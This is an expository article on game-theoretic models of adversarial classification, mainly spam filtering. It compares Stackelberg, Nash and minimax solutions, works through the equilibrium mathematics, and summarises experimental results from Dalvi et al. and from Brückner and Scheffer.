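# Stackelberg and Nash models of adversarial classification, and the robustness guarantees they support

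## The classification game, its equilibria and what counts as a guarantee

Adversarial classification is the study of machine-learning classifiers that receive some of their inputs from people who want those inputs misclassified. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as mail into wanted and unwanted, files into harmless and malicious, or requests to a language model into acceptable and unacceptable. People who train classifiers usually assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an adversary has good reason to make that assumption false. For more than twenty years, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on someone else's decisions, to work out what a classifier can still achieve against an adversary.

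Spam filtering is an everyday example of adversarial classification. A mail provider trains a filter on old messages. A sender whose advertisement now lands in the junk folder rewords it, pads it with innocent chat and sends it again. The filter hasn't changed, but the provider measured its error rate on messages that this sender no longer sends. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) models this situation and cites an FBI estimate that email scams cost close to $12 billion between 2013 and 2018. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), the sender's move is an evasion attack, a change to an input that alters the output of a classifier already in use. Poisoning, which tampers with the training data, is a different attack and leads to different games.

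### The parts of the game

To model the spam story as a game, we have to specify what each side can choose, what it gets from every combination of choices, and what it sees before choosing.

One player chooses a classifier. The literature calls this player "the classifier" or "the learner", though the people who train it make the choices. In the model of Benfield and colleagues, they choose a weight for each feature of a message, such as whether a certain word occurs. The attacker in that model chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws new spam from it. More often, a model's attacker starts from a given message or picture and may replace it with any variant in a fixed set, called its perturbation set. For pictures, this set typically contains everything within some small distance ε of the original. For text, the set is harder to define because the variants have to keep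 the meaning of the message.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. The classifier's payoff is usually its loss with the sign reversed. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and general-sum otherwise. The spam game of Benfield and colleagues is general-sum because the learner's loss covers both the old mail and the attacker's new mail, while the attacker's loss covers only the new mail. The totals would not cancel even if the two sides' losses on every new message were exact opposites. The players' motives can also make a game general-sum. In earlier work, Brückner and Scheffer gave the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not simply the reverse of an email provider's wish to sort mail correctly.

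The models also differ in the order of moves. The leader commits to a choice first, and the follower sees that choice and responds. Benfield and colleagues make the learner the leader, since the filter is already running when the spammer starts to edit. Other models put the attacker first or let both sides move simultaneously. Moves count as simultaneous if neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, even if they act at different times.

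A threat model fully specifies what the attacker can change, what they know, what they want and what they may repeat. NIST sorts attacks in a similar way, by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, to "black-box" attackers, who may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

### Errors under attack

The usual measure of how a classifier does in such a game is its adversarial risk, the expected error rate when each input is replaced by the worst one in its perturbation set. For a classifier $h$, with $x$ an input, $y$ its true class and $N(x)$ its perturbation set, it is

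$$R_{\text{adv}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, use this definition with $N(x)$ a ball of radius ε. It is not the only one in use. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares several and shows that some of them are equivalent, after some care about which sets of inputs have a well-defined probability at all.

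Suppose a filter sorts nine messages out of ten correctly, but some permitted rewording would fool it on three of those nine. Its ordinary error rate is 10% and its adversarial risk is 40%. If a tester runs an automatic attack that finds only one of the three rewordings, the tester will report an adversarial risk of 20%. An attack within the perturbation set gives a lower bound on the true risk for the same inputs, but the true risk can be much higher because the attack may miss changes that would work. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this shortfall the model's "obscurity" to the attack, and found that it could be very large. PixelDefend, an image defence of the time, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its inventors had tested it with, but less than 10% under a better search.

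Adversarial risk is also an average over inputs. A filter with an adversarial risk of 1% may still fail on one particular message, and if that message matters enough, the average is the wrong measure. Uesato and colleagues use a separate term, worst-case risk, for the largest loss on any input that can occur.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

The classifier plays a strategy $s$ and the attacker a strategy $t$, with payoffs $U(s,t)$ to the classifier and $V(s,t)$ to the attacker. A strategy can be pure (a single choice) or mixed (a probability distribution over choices). When strategies are mixed, $U$ and $V$ are expected payoffs. A best response to $s$ is any $t$ that maximizes $V(s,t)$. There may be several, and $B(s)$ is the set of them.

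A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(s^*,t^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy:

$$U(s^*,t^*)\ge U(s,t^*)\ \text{for every } s,\qquad V(s^*,t^*)\ge V(s^*,t)\ \text{for every } t.$$

Nash equilibrium is the standard solution when neither side sees the other's choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), for instance, computes it for an attacker and a defender who both adapt fully. Using it to predict what people will do requires further assumptions. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, lists the usual ones, which are that the game and both players' rationality are common knowledge between the players. If there are several equilibria, the prediction also requires a way to select one.

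A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond. When the follower has several best responses the definition needs a rule for ties. The equilibrium is strong if ties go in the leader's favour and weak if they go against, so with the classifier as leader the two versions maximise different things:

$$\text{strong: } \max_s\max_{t\in B(s)}U(s,t),\qquad \text{weak: } \max_s\min_{t\in B(s)}U(s,t).$$

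Benfield and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic and pessimistic, and sensibly choose the pessimistic one because a spammer has no reason to help the filter. Under either assumption, the commitment has to be real. Conitzer (2016) stresses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the leader must be unable to reverse it and the follower must see it before moving.

Both concepts involve $V$, the attacker's payoff. The guaranteed payoff of a strategy leaves it out:

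$$G(s)=\min_{t}U(s,t).$$

This is the least that $s$ can yield against any permitted choice of the opponent, whatever the opponent wants. The strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is the classifier's minimax strategy, so called because it makes the largest loss as small as possible. (Game theorists who count in payoffs call the same strategy maximin. If a largest or smallest value exists only as a limit, the formulas need suprema and infima.)

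The weak Stackelberg value, also called "pessimistic", takes a minimum only over $B(s)$, the attacker's best responses, so it is not a guarantee. The minimum in $G(s)$ is over everything the attacker can do. For any fixed $s$, $G(s)$ is therefore at most the weak value, which is at most the strong value.

### A game with four outcomes

A very small game in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows how far apart these quantities can be. The paper is mostly about posting guards at targets such as airport terminals. In the game, the row player chooses a or b, the column player chooses c or d, and each cell lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

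| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players move simultaneously, the row player should choose a, because its payoff is one unit higher than b's in either column. The column player can work this out and chooses c to get 1 instead of 0. So the only Nash equilibrium is (a, c), and the row player gets 1.

If the row player leads, committing to b for certain raises its payoff to 2, because the follower then prefers d. Committing to play a and b with equal probability can do better still. The follower then expects 0.5 from either c or d, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing d, the leader expects 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

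If the follower plays *c* instead, the same commitment gives the leader half of 1 plus half of 0, or 0.5. The leader gets at least 1 by always playing *a*.

| Leader's commitment | Payoff if follower plays c | Payoff if follower plays d | Follower's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | 3 | c |
| half a, half b | 0.5 | 2.5 | either |
| 49% a, 51% b | 0.49 | 2.49 | d |
| always b | 0 | 2 | d |

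The strategy with the higher equilibrium value therefore has the lower guaranteed payoff. In general, commitment does not lower the leader's equilibrium value if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because the leader can always commit to a Nash strategy and do at least as well as in that equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a more careful version in which the whole set of the leader's equilibrium payoffs compares favourably with the Nash payoffs. These results do not cover a follower who does anything other than best-respond.

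This has little to do with the tie, which Conitzer removes by shifting a little probability to b. At 49% a and 51% b, the follower strictly prefers d, and the leader expects 2.49. The guaranteed payoff is still only 0.49. Suppose the leader has slightly misjudged the follower, whose payoff at (b, d) is really 0.9 instead of 1. Then d is worth about 0.46 to the follower and c is worth 0.49, so the follower plays c and the leader gets 0.49 instead of the expected 2.49. Much the same happens if the follower does not see the leader's commitment, since a follower who expects a will play c. Putting more weight on b would make the follower's choice of d less sensitive to such mistakes, but would lower the guarantee further.

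### Bounds and predictions

Always playing a guarantees a payoff of at least 1 against any opponent limited to c and d, even one who is spiteful, confused or badly informed. The payoff of 2.5 from playing half and half is a prediction, which assumes that the opponent has the payoffs in the table, sees the commitment, responds optimally and breaks ties in the committing player's favour.

A bound on a classifier's loss has the form "for every attacker in class T, the loss is at most L", and its proof has to cover everything that members of T can do. A prediction has the form "an attacker with these aims and this knowledge will do such-and-such, and the loss will then be L". Bounds are conditional too, so one proved for senders who change at most three words may not hold for a sender who changes four. Both kinds of claim rely on a correct list of what the attacker can do and on the model's assumptions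 about the data, but a prediction also relies on a correct account of the attacker's aims and knowledge.

A player's payoff at a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium is not necessarily a lower bound on what that player will get. Sorin discusses an example from Aumann and Maschler in which the first player picks top or bottom and the second picks left or right. The first player gets 2 at top-left, 1 at bottom-right and 0 elsewhere, while the second gets 1 at top-right and bottom-left and 0 elsewhere. In the only equilibrium, the first player picks top half the time and has an expected payoff of 2/3. But if the second player always picks right, that strategy yields only 1/2. The first player's minimax strategy, which is to pick top a third of the time, yields an expected 2/3 whatever the second player does. It therefore guarantees the equilibrium payoff, which the equilibrium strategy does not,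 and Sorin sees no strong argument for the equilibrium strategy in a game played once.

Most of the evidence defenders have is weaker than either kind of claim. NIST describes many defences against attacks on machine learning as empirical, meaning people adopt them because they seem to work, without a security proof. Test results for such defences cover only the attacks someone has tried.

A leader might still prefer a prediction to a bound, because securing the bound can mean giving up a higher payoff. In the table above, a leader who insists on the guarantee takes 1 and gives up the chance of 2.5, which is a large loss if the follower really is as described. Brückner and Scheffer objected to zero-sum models of spam for this reason. Such models assume an adversary whose only goal is to hurt the filter, and a fraudster after money may have a different goal.

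### Where the two come together

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best responses to $s$ are exactly the choices that are worst for the classifier, so $B(s)$ is the set of minimisers of $U(s,t)$ over $t$. How the attacker breaks ties therefore doesn't affect the classifier's payoff, and the strong figure, the weak figure and the guaranteed payoff are equal for each $s$.

The order of moves may still matter. Let $L(s,t)=-U(s,t)$ be the classifier's loss, which the attacker now wants to raise. Then

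$$\max_t\min_s L(s,t)\ \le\ \min_s\max_t L(s,t).$$

The attacker moves first on the left side of the inequality and second on the right, and whoever moves second adapts to the first move. For any $s_0$ and $t_0$, $\min_s L(s,t_0)\le L(s_0,t_0)\le \max_t L(s_0,t)$. Since the left term is at most the right term for every choice of $s_0$ and $t_0$, this remains true when we maximize the left term over $t_0$ and minimize the right term over $s_0$. The duality gap is the right side minus the left, which is the classifier's loss when the attacker moves second minus its loss when the attacker moves first.

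In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies and stakes of 1, whoever moves second wins, so the gap between the payoffs from moving first and moving second is 2. With mixed strategies the gap is zero. A player who commits to playing each hand with probability one third loses nothing on average, even if the opponent knows those probabilities. Conitzer uses this example to show that commitment does no harm here if the player commits to the right mixture. Committing to a mixed strategy is different from drawing a pure strategy at random and revealing it, so a guarantee for a randomised classifier depends on keeping the draw hidden until the attacker has moved.

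John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always works in finite games. If each player has finitely many pure strategies, the game is zero-sum and both may mix, then the two sides of the inequality are equal, and their common value is the value of the game. Conitzer draws the consequence for equilibria: a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player is playing a minimax strategy, and the leader's optimal mixed commitments are those same strategies. So Nash and Stackelberg equilibria give the same value, and nobody gains or loses by going first. The entry *Minimax principle* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an equivalent condition, which in terms of the classifier's loss is

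$$L(s^*,t)\le L(s^*,t^*)\le L(s,t^*)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } t.$$

The left half guarantees that the classifier's expected loss from $s^*$ is at most the value, whichever permitted $t$ the attacker picks. An attacker who has other motives or misreads the filter therefore can't cause a larger expected loss than an ideal opponent could. Von Neumann's theorem covers only finite games, so classifiers that take continuous inputs need a separate argument.

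## Spam filtering solved as a one-round reply, a leader's problem and a simultaneous game

Researchers have solved the spam game in at least three ways. In 2004 a group at the University of Washington let each side move once and found the filter's best reply to a spammer who doesn't expect one. Researchers in Potsdam solved a different version in 2011 with the filter as leader, and again in 2012 with both sides moving at once. Each solution gives a mail provider a filter to install and a forecast of how well it will do. All of the forecasts depend on what the spammer does, and the 2004 forecast is extremely sensitive to it.

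### One move each

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give each side a payoff that averages over all mail. Let $C$ be the filter, which labels a message as spam or legitimate, and let $A$ be the spammer's rule for rewriting messages. The payoffs to the filter and the spammer are

$$U=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\big[u(C(A(x)),y)-m(x)\big],\qquad V=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\big[v(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\big].$$

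Here $u$ and $v$ are the two sides' payoffs from a verdict, $m(x)$ is the cost of measuring the features that the filter uses, and $W$ is the cost of rewriting. The cost of measuring the words in an email is negligible, so $m$ drops out. The spammer can rewrite only spam. $W$ includes both the effort of rewriting and the loss to the spammer if the new message no longer helps to sell the product.

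In the experiments, the spammer gains 20 for each spam message that passes the filter and loses 1 for each word added or replaced. The filter gains 1 for each correct classification, loses 1 for each missed spam message and loses 10, 100 or 1000 for each legitimate message it blocks. The game is general-sum because the spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail.

Dalvi and colleagues do not try to compute a Nash equilibrium, although they state that one always exists in the special case where each rewriting either has unit cost or is impossible. One reason is the size of the problem. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible filters, so ten words allow $2^{1024}$ filters. Even the special case requires the probability of every possible message, which neither side has. They also object that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent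 who plays optimally. They call this assumption "highly unrealistic" for spam and note that standard game theory does not prescribe a strategy when it fails.

The two sides therefore take turns. The provider trains a filter on untampered mail. The spammer finds the best attack on that filter, assuming the provider is unaware of any attack. The provider then finds the best filter against that attack. Each side knows the other's payoffs, and the spammer knows the original filter exactly (attackers who have to learn a filter by sending it test messages come later).

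The original filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats words as independent within each class. For each word, it divides the word's frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail. It multiplies these ratios together, and by the ratio of spam to legitimate mail, to get the odds that a message is spam. It blocks the message if the odds exceed a threshold that depends on the payoffs. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the threshold is $(1+10)/(1+1)=5.5$.

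The logarithms of the ratios add up, which simplifies the spammer's problem. Call the amount by which a blocked message's log odds exceed the threshold its gap. Each possible edit $j$ costs $W_j$ and lowers the log odds by $g_j$. The spammer sets $\delta_j$ to 1 for the edits to make and 0 for the rest, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_j W_j\,\delta_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j\ \ge\ \text{gap}(x),\qquad \delta_j\in\{0,1\},$$

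with at most one edit per feature. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, but rounding the log odds to a grid makes it manageable. The spammer sends the cheapest disguise if it costs less than the 20 units at stake, and otherwise sends the original.

The provider can run the same calculation and so knows which disguise each spam message will end up in. Bayes' rule then needs only one new ingredient, the probability of seeing message $x'$ among spam after the attack:

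$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

The provider adds up the probabilities of all spam messages that the spammer would turn into $x'$, including $x'$ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same.

### A filter with three words

Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that the filter looks for only three words. "Free" occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, "meeting" in 10% and 50%, and "thesis" in 20% and 40%. The spammer can add words but can't remove any.

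A message that contains "free" but neither "meeting" nor "thesis" has odds of 19.2. Having "free" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, lacking "meeting" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and lacking "thesis" by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. The filter blocks the message because its odds are above 5.5, and its gap is ln 19.2 − ln 5.5 = 1.25. Adding "thesis" lowers the log odds by only 0.98, but adding "meeting" lowers them by 2.20, so the smallest disguise that works is the single word "meeting". It reduces the odds to 2.1, and the message gets through. A message with both "free" and "thesis" has odds of 7.2, and adding "meeting" gets that one through too. All other messages get through unchanged.

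The ordinary filter therefore blocks exactly the messages that contain "free" but not "meeting". These make up 72% of spam before the attack and none of it afterwards.

The provider now replies with a new filter. Before the attack, 6.4% of spam contained "free" and "meeting" but not "thesis". The attack moves another 57.6% of spam into this group, bringing the total to 64%, compared with 3% of legitimate mail. The odds are now 21.3, so the filter blocks these messages. It also blocks messages with all three words, whose odds rise from 0.8 to 8. But it lets through every message with "free" and without "meeting", because in the model, spammers no longer send those.

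| Filter | Spam missed if the spammer adds "meeting" as predicted | Spam missed if the spammer changes nothing | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: blocks "free" without "meeting" | 100% | 28% | 5% |
| Reply: blocks "free" with "meeting" | 20% | 92% | 5% |
| Blocks every message with "free" | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The reply works very well against the predicted spammer but terribly against one who changes nothing. The filter in the last row misses 20% of spam however many words the spammer adds, but it blocks twice as much legitimate mail. With the penalty of 10, that filter guarantees a payoff of 0.25 per message, while the reply's payoff is 0.525 if the prediction is right and −0.195 if the spammer changes nothing.

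The 2004 solution is not a Nash equilibrium, because once the provider has installed the reply, the spammer would gain by going back to the original messages. It isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium with the filter as leader either, since the spammer responded to the ordinary filter, not the one now in use.

### The results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spam messages that the list received. They simulated one spammer who adds up to 20 words, another who pays by the character and can add up to 200, and another who replaces up to 20 words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. With the false-positive penalty at 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

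| Attack | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Word insertion gets every spam message past the ordinary filter. The aware filter misses 93, almost exactly as many as the ordinary filter missed before the attack, so it apparently detects nearly all of the disguised messages. The provider knew the exact procedure used to disguise them, which makes this result less surprising. The synonym attack remained more damaging even against the aware filter.

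The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages, while the aware filter blocked one under the synonym attack and none under the others. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the aware filter can let through legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam. But real unaltered spam gets through for the same reason. In the word-insertion test, all 481 spam messages could get past the ordinary filter with changes worth making to the spammer. If the 387 messages that the ordinary filter had caught arrived unaltered, a filter that follows the formula exactly would therefore let them through. A provider could catch them by running both filters, but that would block more legitimate mail and would be a different strategy from the one Dalvi and colleagues derive.

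They also ran the word-insertion game for more rounds. After each round, the spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and attacks that model. The aware filter beat a plain naive Bayes filter in every round, but its payoff kept alternating between two values. The three-word example shows why. Once spammers pad their messages with "meeting", the next model treats the word as a sign of spam, so they drop it. The word then appears only in legitimate mail, so the model after that treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammers start using it again.

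### The filter as leader

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the spammer responds to the filter that the provider installs. The filter gives each message $x$ a score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights, and blocks the message if the score is positive. The follower is a single player representing everyone who sends mail, honest or not. This player sees $w$ and then changes each old message $x_i$ into a new one, $\dot x_i$.

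Both players want low costs. If all messages matter equally, the filter's cost $L$ and the senders' cost $K$ are

$$L(w,\dot x)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell_f(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|^2,\qquad K(w,\dot x)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell_a(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_a}{2n}\sum_i\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The loss $\ell_f$ is high for wrong verdicts and $\ell_a$ is high for verdicts that the senders dislike. The number $\rho_a$ is the price of editing, which grows with the square of the distance between the old message and the new one. The number $\rho_f$ penalises large weights, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely. The leader's problem is

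$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot x\in B(w)} L(w,\dot x),$$

where $B(w)$ contains the changes that minimise $K$ for the given filter. Ties go against the filter, so the solution is a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. To evaluate a single candidate filter, the provider has to solve the senders' whole problem. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even if every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer get around this by assuming that $\ell_a$ is convex and smooth and that senders can move a message to any point in the feature space. The squared editing cost then makes $K$ strictly convex in $\dot x$, which means that the senders have exactly one best response in the feature space and the rule for ties no longer matters. Setting the derivative of $K$ to zero gives that response:

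$$\dot x_i=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{1}{\rho_a}\,\ell_a'\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big).$$

Each message moves in the direction that lowers its score fastest. It moves further if editing is cheap or if the sender still has a lot to gain from a lower score. Substituting the response into the filter's cost leaves a single program with no optimisation inside it:

$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell_f\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

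subject to the equation for each $\tau_i$. Standard solvers can handle this, although the program isn't convex and they may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. The assumption about the feature space is also generous to spammers. A real email either contains a word or doesn't, whereas the senders in the model can move to points that correspond to no email at all.

Brückner and Scheffer try three choices of $\ell_a$, each modeling a different kind of opponent. With a linear loss, $\ell_a(z)=z$, senders always want a lower score, whatever the current one is. Then $\tau_i=-1/\rho_a$ for every message, and every score falls by $\|w\|^2/\rho_a$. If the squared length of $w$ is 4 and the editing penalty $\rho_a$ is 8, every score falls by half a point. The provider can prepare by requiring a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail, and the resulting optimization problem is equivalent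 to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins.

A logistic loss, $\ell_a(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, is more realistic because it flattens out once a message is safely below the threshold, so senders whose mail already gets through have little reason to edit it. In the solutions with a low penalty on editing ($\rho_a=4$), senders added about 15 words to each spam message and removed about 18, but added and removed fewer than two words per legitimate message. The model does not explicitly distinguish honest from dishonest senders, so this difference comes entirely from their incentives.

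In the worst-case version, the senders' loss is the filter's loss with the sign reversed. The reduction to a single program no longer applies because the two losses can't both be convex unless they are linear. Brückner and Scheffer rewrite this version as minimising the largest loss over edits of a limited size. Of the three versions, this one comes closest to a bound because it covers every permitted edit, not only the one senders prefer. However, it covers only edits to the training messages, not future messages.

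### Both sides at once

Brückner and Scheffer think spammers can often test messages against a filter, which puts them in the follower's position. A year later, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) argued for simultaneous moves in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. Email providers don't publish full descriptions of their filters, so it is usually pessimistic to assume that the follower knows everything about the filter. They keep the two cost functions and look for a Nash equilibrium.

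They limit when a provider should play such an equilibrium. They argue that playing one is rational for the adversary only if both sides move simultaneously, know each other's costs and options, and minimise their own costs, and if there is only one equilibrium. With two equilibria, the provider may prepare for one while the spammer plays the other, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad for either of them. The 2011 paper similarly warns that if the spammer deviates from the equilibrium, both players may fare arbitrarily poorly. Playing the equilibrium therefore does not by itself limit the filter's loss.

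Proving that there is only one equilibrium turned out to be harder than it first looked. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already announced conditions for uniqueness, but Kanzow found a mistake in the proof. The argument concerned a matrix that records how each player's marginal cost changes when either player's choice changes. The proof split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum. That doesn't follow, as a small example shows:

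$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but the sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

The 2012 proof splits the matrix into three parts and relies on positive definiteness, a stronger property that does survive addition. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties on weights and edits are strongly convex, and both players choose from bounded, closed, convex sets. For uniqueness, the two losses must also have the same curvature, and the penalties must be large enough compared with the losses. A further technical condition concerns how costs may differ between messages. For the logistic version with equal weights, the requirement on the penalties comes down to

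$$\rho_f\,\rho_a\ \ge\ 1.$$

If spammers can edit their messages easily, the provider has to keep the filter's weights small to meet the condition. With $\rho_a=8$, for example, $\rho_f$ must be at least 0.125. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms repeatedly from random starting points, and every run reached the same equilibrium even with $\rho_f$ at a quarter of the required value. At much smaller values, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

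The provider also has to know $\rho_a$, the spammer's penalty for editing. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by checking which value worked best on slightly newer mail. The choice made almost no difference there, but it mattered on the later test mail. They fixed it at 8 for the logistic version. A wrong value gives the equilibrium of a different game, and errors in the assumed penalties are discussed later.

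To see what the equilibrium buys if the spammer really does play it, they ran a partly artificial test. They trained an ordinary logistic regression filter and its Nash counterpart on samples of 400 messages. They then tested both on original mail and on mail rewritten according to the equilibrium, which they computed from a separate sample. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of blocked messages that really are spam. On mail from an email service provider, the results were as follows:

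| Filter | Original mail | Mail rewritten according to the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Nash logistic regression | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The Nash filter scores about the same in both cases. Compared with the ordinary filter, it scores three points lower if the spammer does nothing and just over one point higher if the spammer plays the equilibrium. The pattern was similar on three other collections, with smaller losses on unaltered mail. Both filters were tested on the same rewritten mail, though. A spammer who targeted the ordinary filter specifically might have hurt it more, and the Nash filter might have done worse against a spammer with other motives.

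### Four collections of later mail

The 2011 paper compares the Stackelberg and Nash filters on real mail. Brückner and Scheffer used four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each: mail from an email service provider, public mailing lists combined with spam from a trap address, their own newsletters and other mail, and a public test collection from 2007. They sorted each collection by date, drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, and trained every type of filter on them. They repeated this 20 times with different draws. They split the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and checked whether one method in each pair had a significantly higher F-measure on each block.

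That makes 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table gives significant wins and losses for the filter at the top of each column.

| Opponent | Logistic Stackelberg | Nash | Worst-case Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69–6 | 72–0 | 50–8 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57–5 | 72–0 | 29–0 |
| Logistic Stackelberg | | 14–16 | 9–48 |
| Nash | 16–14 | | 2–57 |

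In 80 comparisons with the Nash filter, the logistic Stackelberg filter won 16, lost 14 and showed no significant difference in the other 50. That is close to a tie, especially as the comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained filters faced every block of a collection. The linear Stackelberg filter did worse against Nash, with 17 wins and 33 losses. The clearest result among the game-based filters is that Nash beat the worst-case version 57 times and lost twice.

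The senders wrote this mail before the experiment, for whatever filters they faced at the time, so none of it was a response to the filters being tested. Neither order of moves took place in the test, so it can't show whether a provider is better off as leader. It measures how well a filter trained on 400 old messages predicts later changes in spam generally. The worst-case filter did this poorly, presumably because it is built for edits that real spammers had no reason to make. But such a filter gives up accuracy on likely mail to limit its losses on hostile mail, and nobody had designed any of the test mail to defeat it. The 57 to 2 result is good evidence about prediction, but very weak evidence about how the two filters would perform under direct attack.

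Most methods scored about the same on the public collection, which covers only a few months of 2007, and Brückner and Scheffer suspect that the spam hardly changed in that time. The game-based filters' advantage also narrowed as the number of training messages grew. In the 2012 paper, which used the same four collections but left out the Stackelberg filters, Nash logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine 57 to 8. One of the two algorithms for finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

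### Newer solvers

If both sides have squared losses, the leader's problem becomes much easier. Suppose a sender wants the message to get the score $z$ and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance for editing it. The score after the best edit is then

$$\frac{w\cdot x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma},$$

which is a weighted average of the original score and the one the sender wants. Larger weights in the filter give the sender more leverage, and if $\|w\|^2=\gamma$ the score ends up exactly halfway. A change of variables turns the whole problem into ordinary least squares with the solution confined to the surface of a sphere.

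*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this version by alternating between solving a system of linear equations and projecting onto the sphere. On artificial data with 30,000 features, 15,000 examples and very few non-zero entries, this method took 0.7 seconds, while an older method that solves the problem as a cone program took 342 seconds, about 500 times as long. On dense data the speed-up was only about twofold, and a rival iterative method was faster on some of the largest problems. On real data about wine, buildings and insurance, the solutions matched the cone program's value to within one part in ten thousand. Computing the leader's best commitment is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for linear predictors with squared losses, though real senders may not have squared losses.

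Benfield and colleagues instead drop the assumptions that the attacker's problem is convex and has a single solution, which makes the attacker harder to compute. They write down equations that any solution must satisfy and solve them numerically. They prove that the attacker can have several best responses, but the proof uses two settings of the attacker's parameters that generate the same message. The filter's loss is the same under both, so the pessimistic rule for ties makes no difference in that case.

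They trained on the oldest 2,000 items in each of two collections, one of emails and one of real and fake Amazon reviews, and tested on later years. On the emails, at least one setting of their model beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003. On the reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, and at least one setting of theirs matched or beat it from 2007 onwards. This comparison favours their model, because a provider has to choose the setting before seeing the later mail. The settings differed in how much artificial spam the attacker contributed, from 5% to 25% of the amount of real spam in the training set. Small amounts worked best, and 25% was the worst choice for the emails in every year but one.

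The results also varied a lot with the attacker's starting point, because nothing in the model stops the attacker from generating messages that no spammer would send. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results when the attacker started close to existing messages. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) instead requires the attacker's new text to keep the original's meaning by staying close to it in cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the vectors that represent the two texts. This makes the attacker more realistic, but the set of permitted texts is no longer convex.

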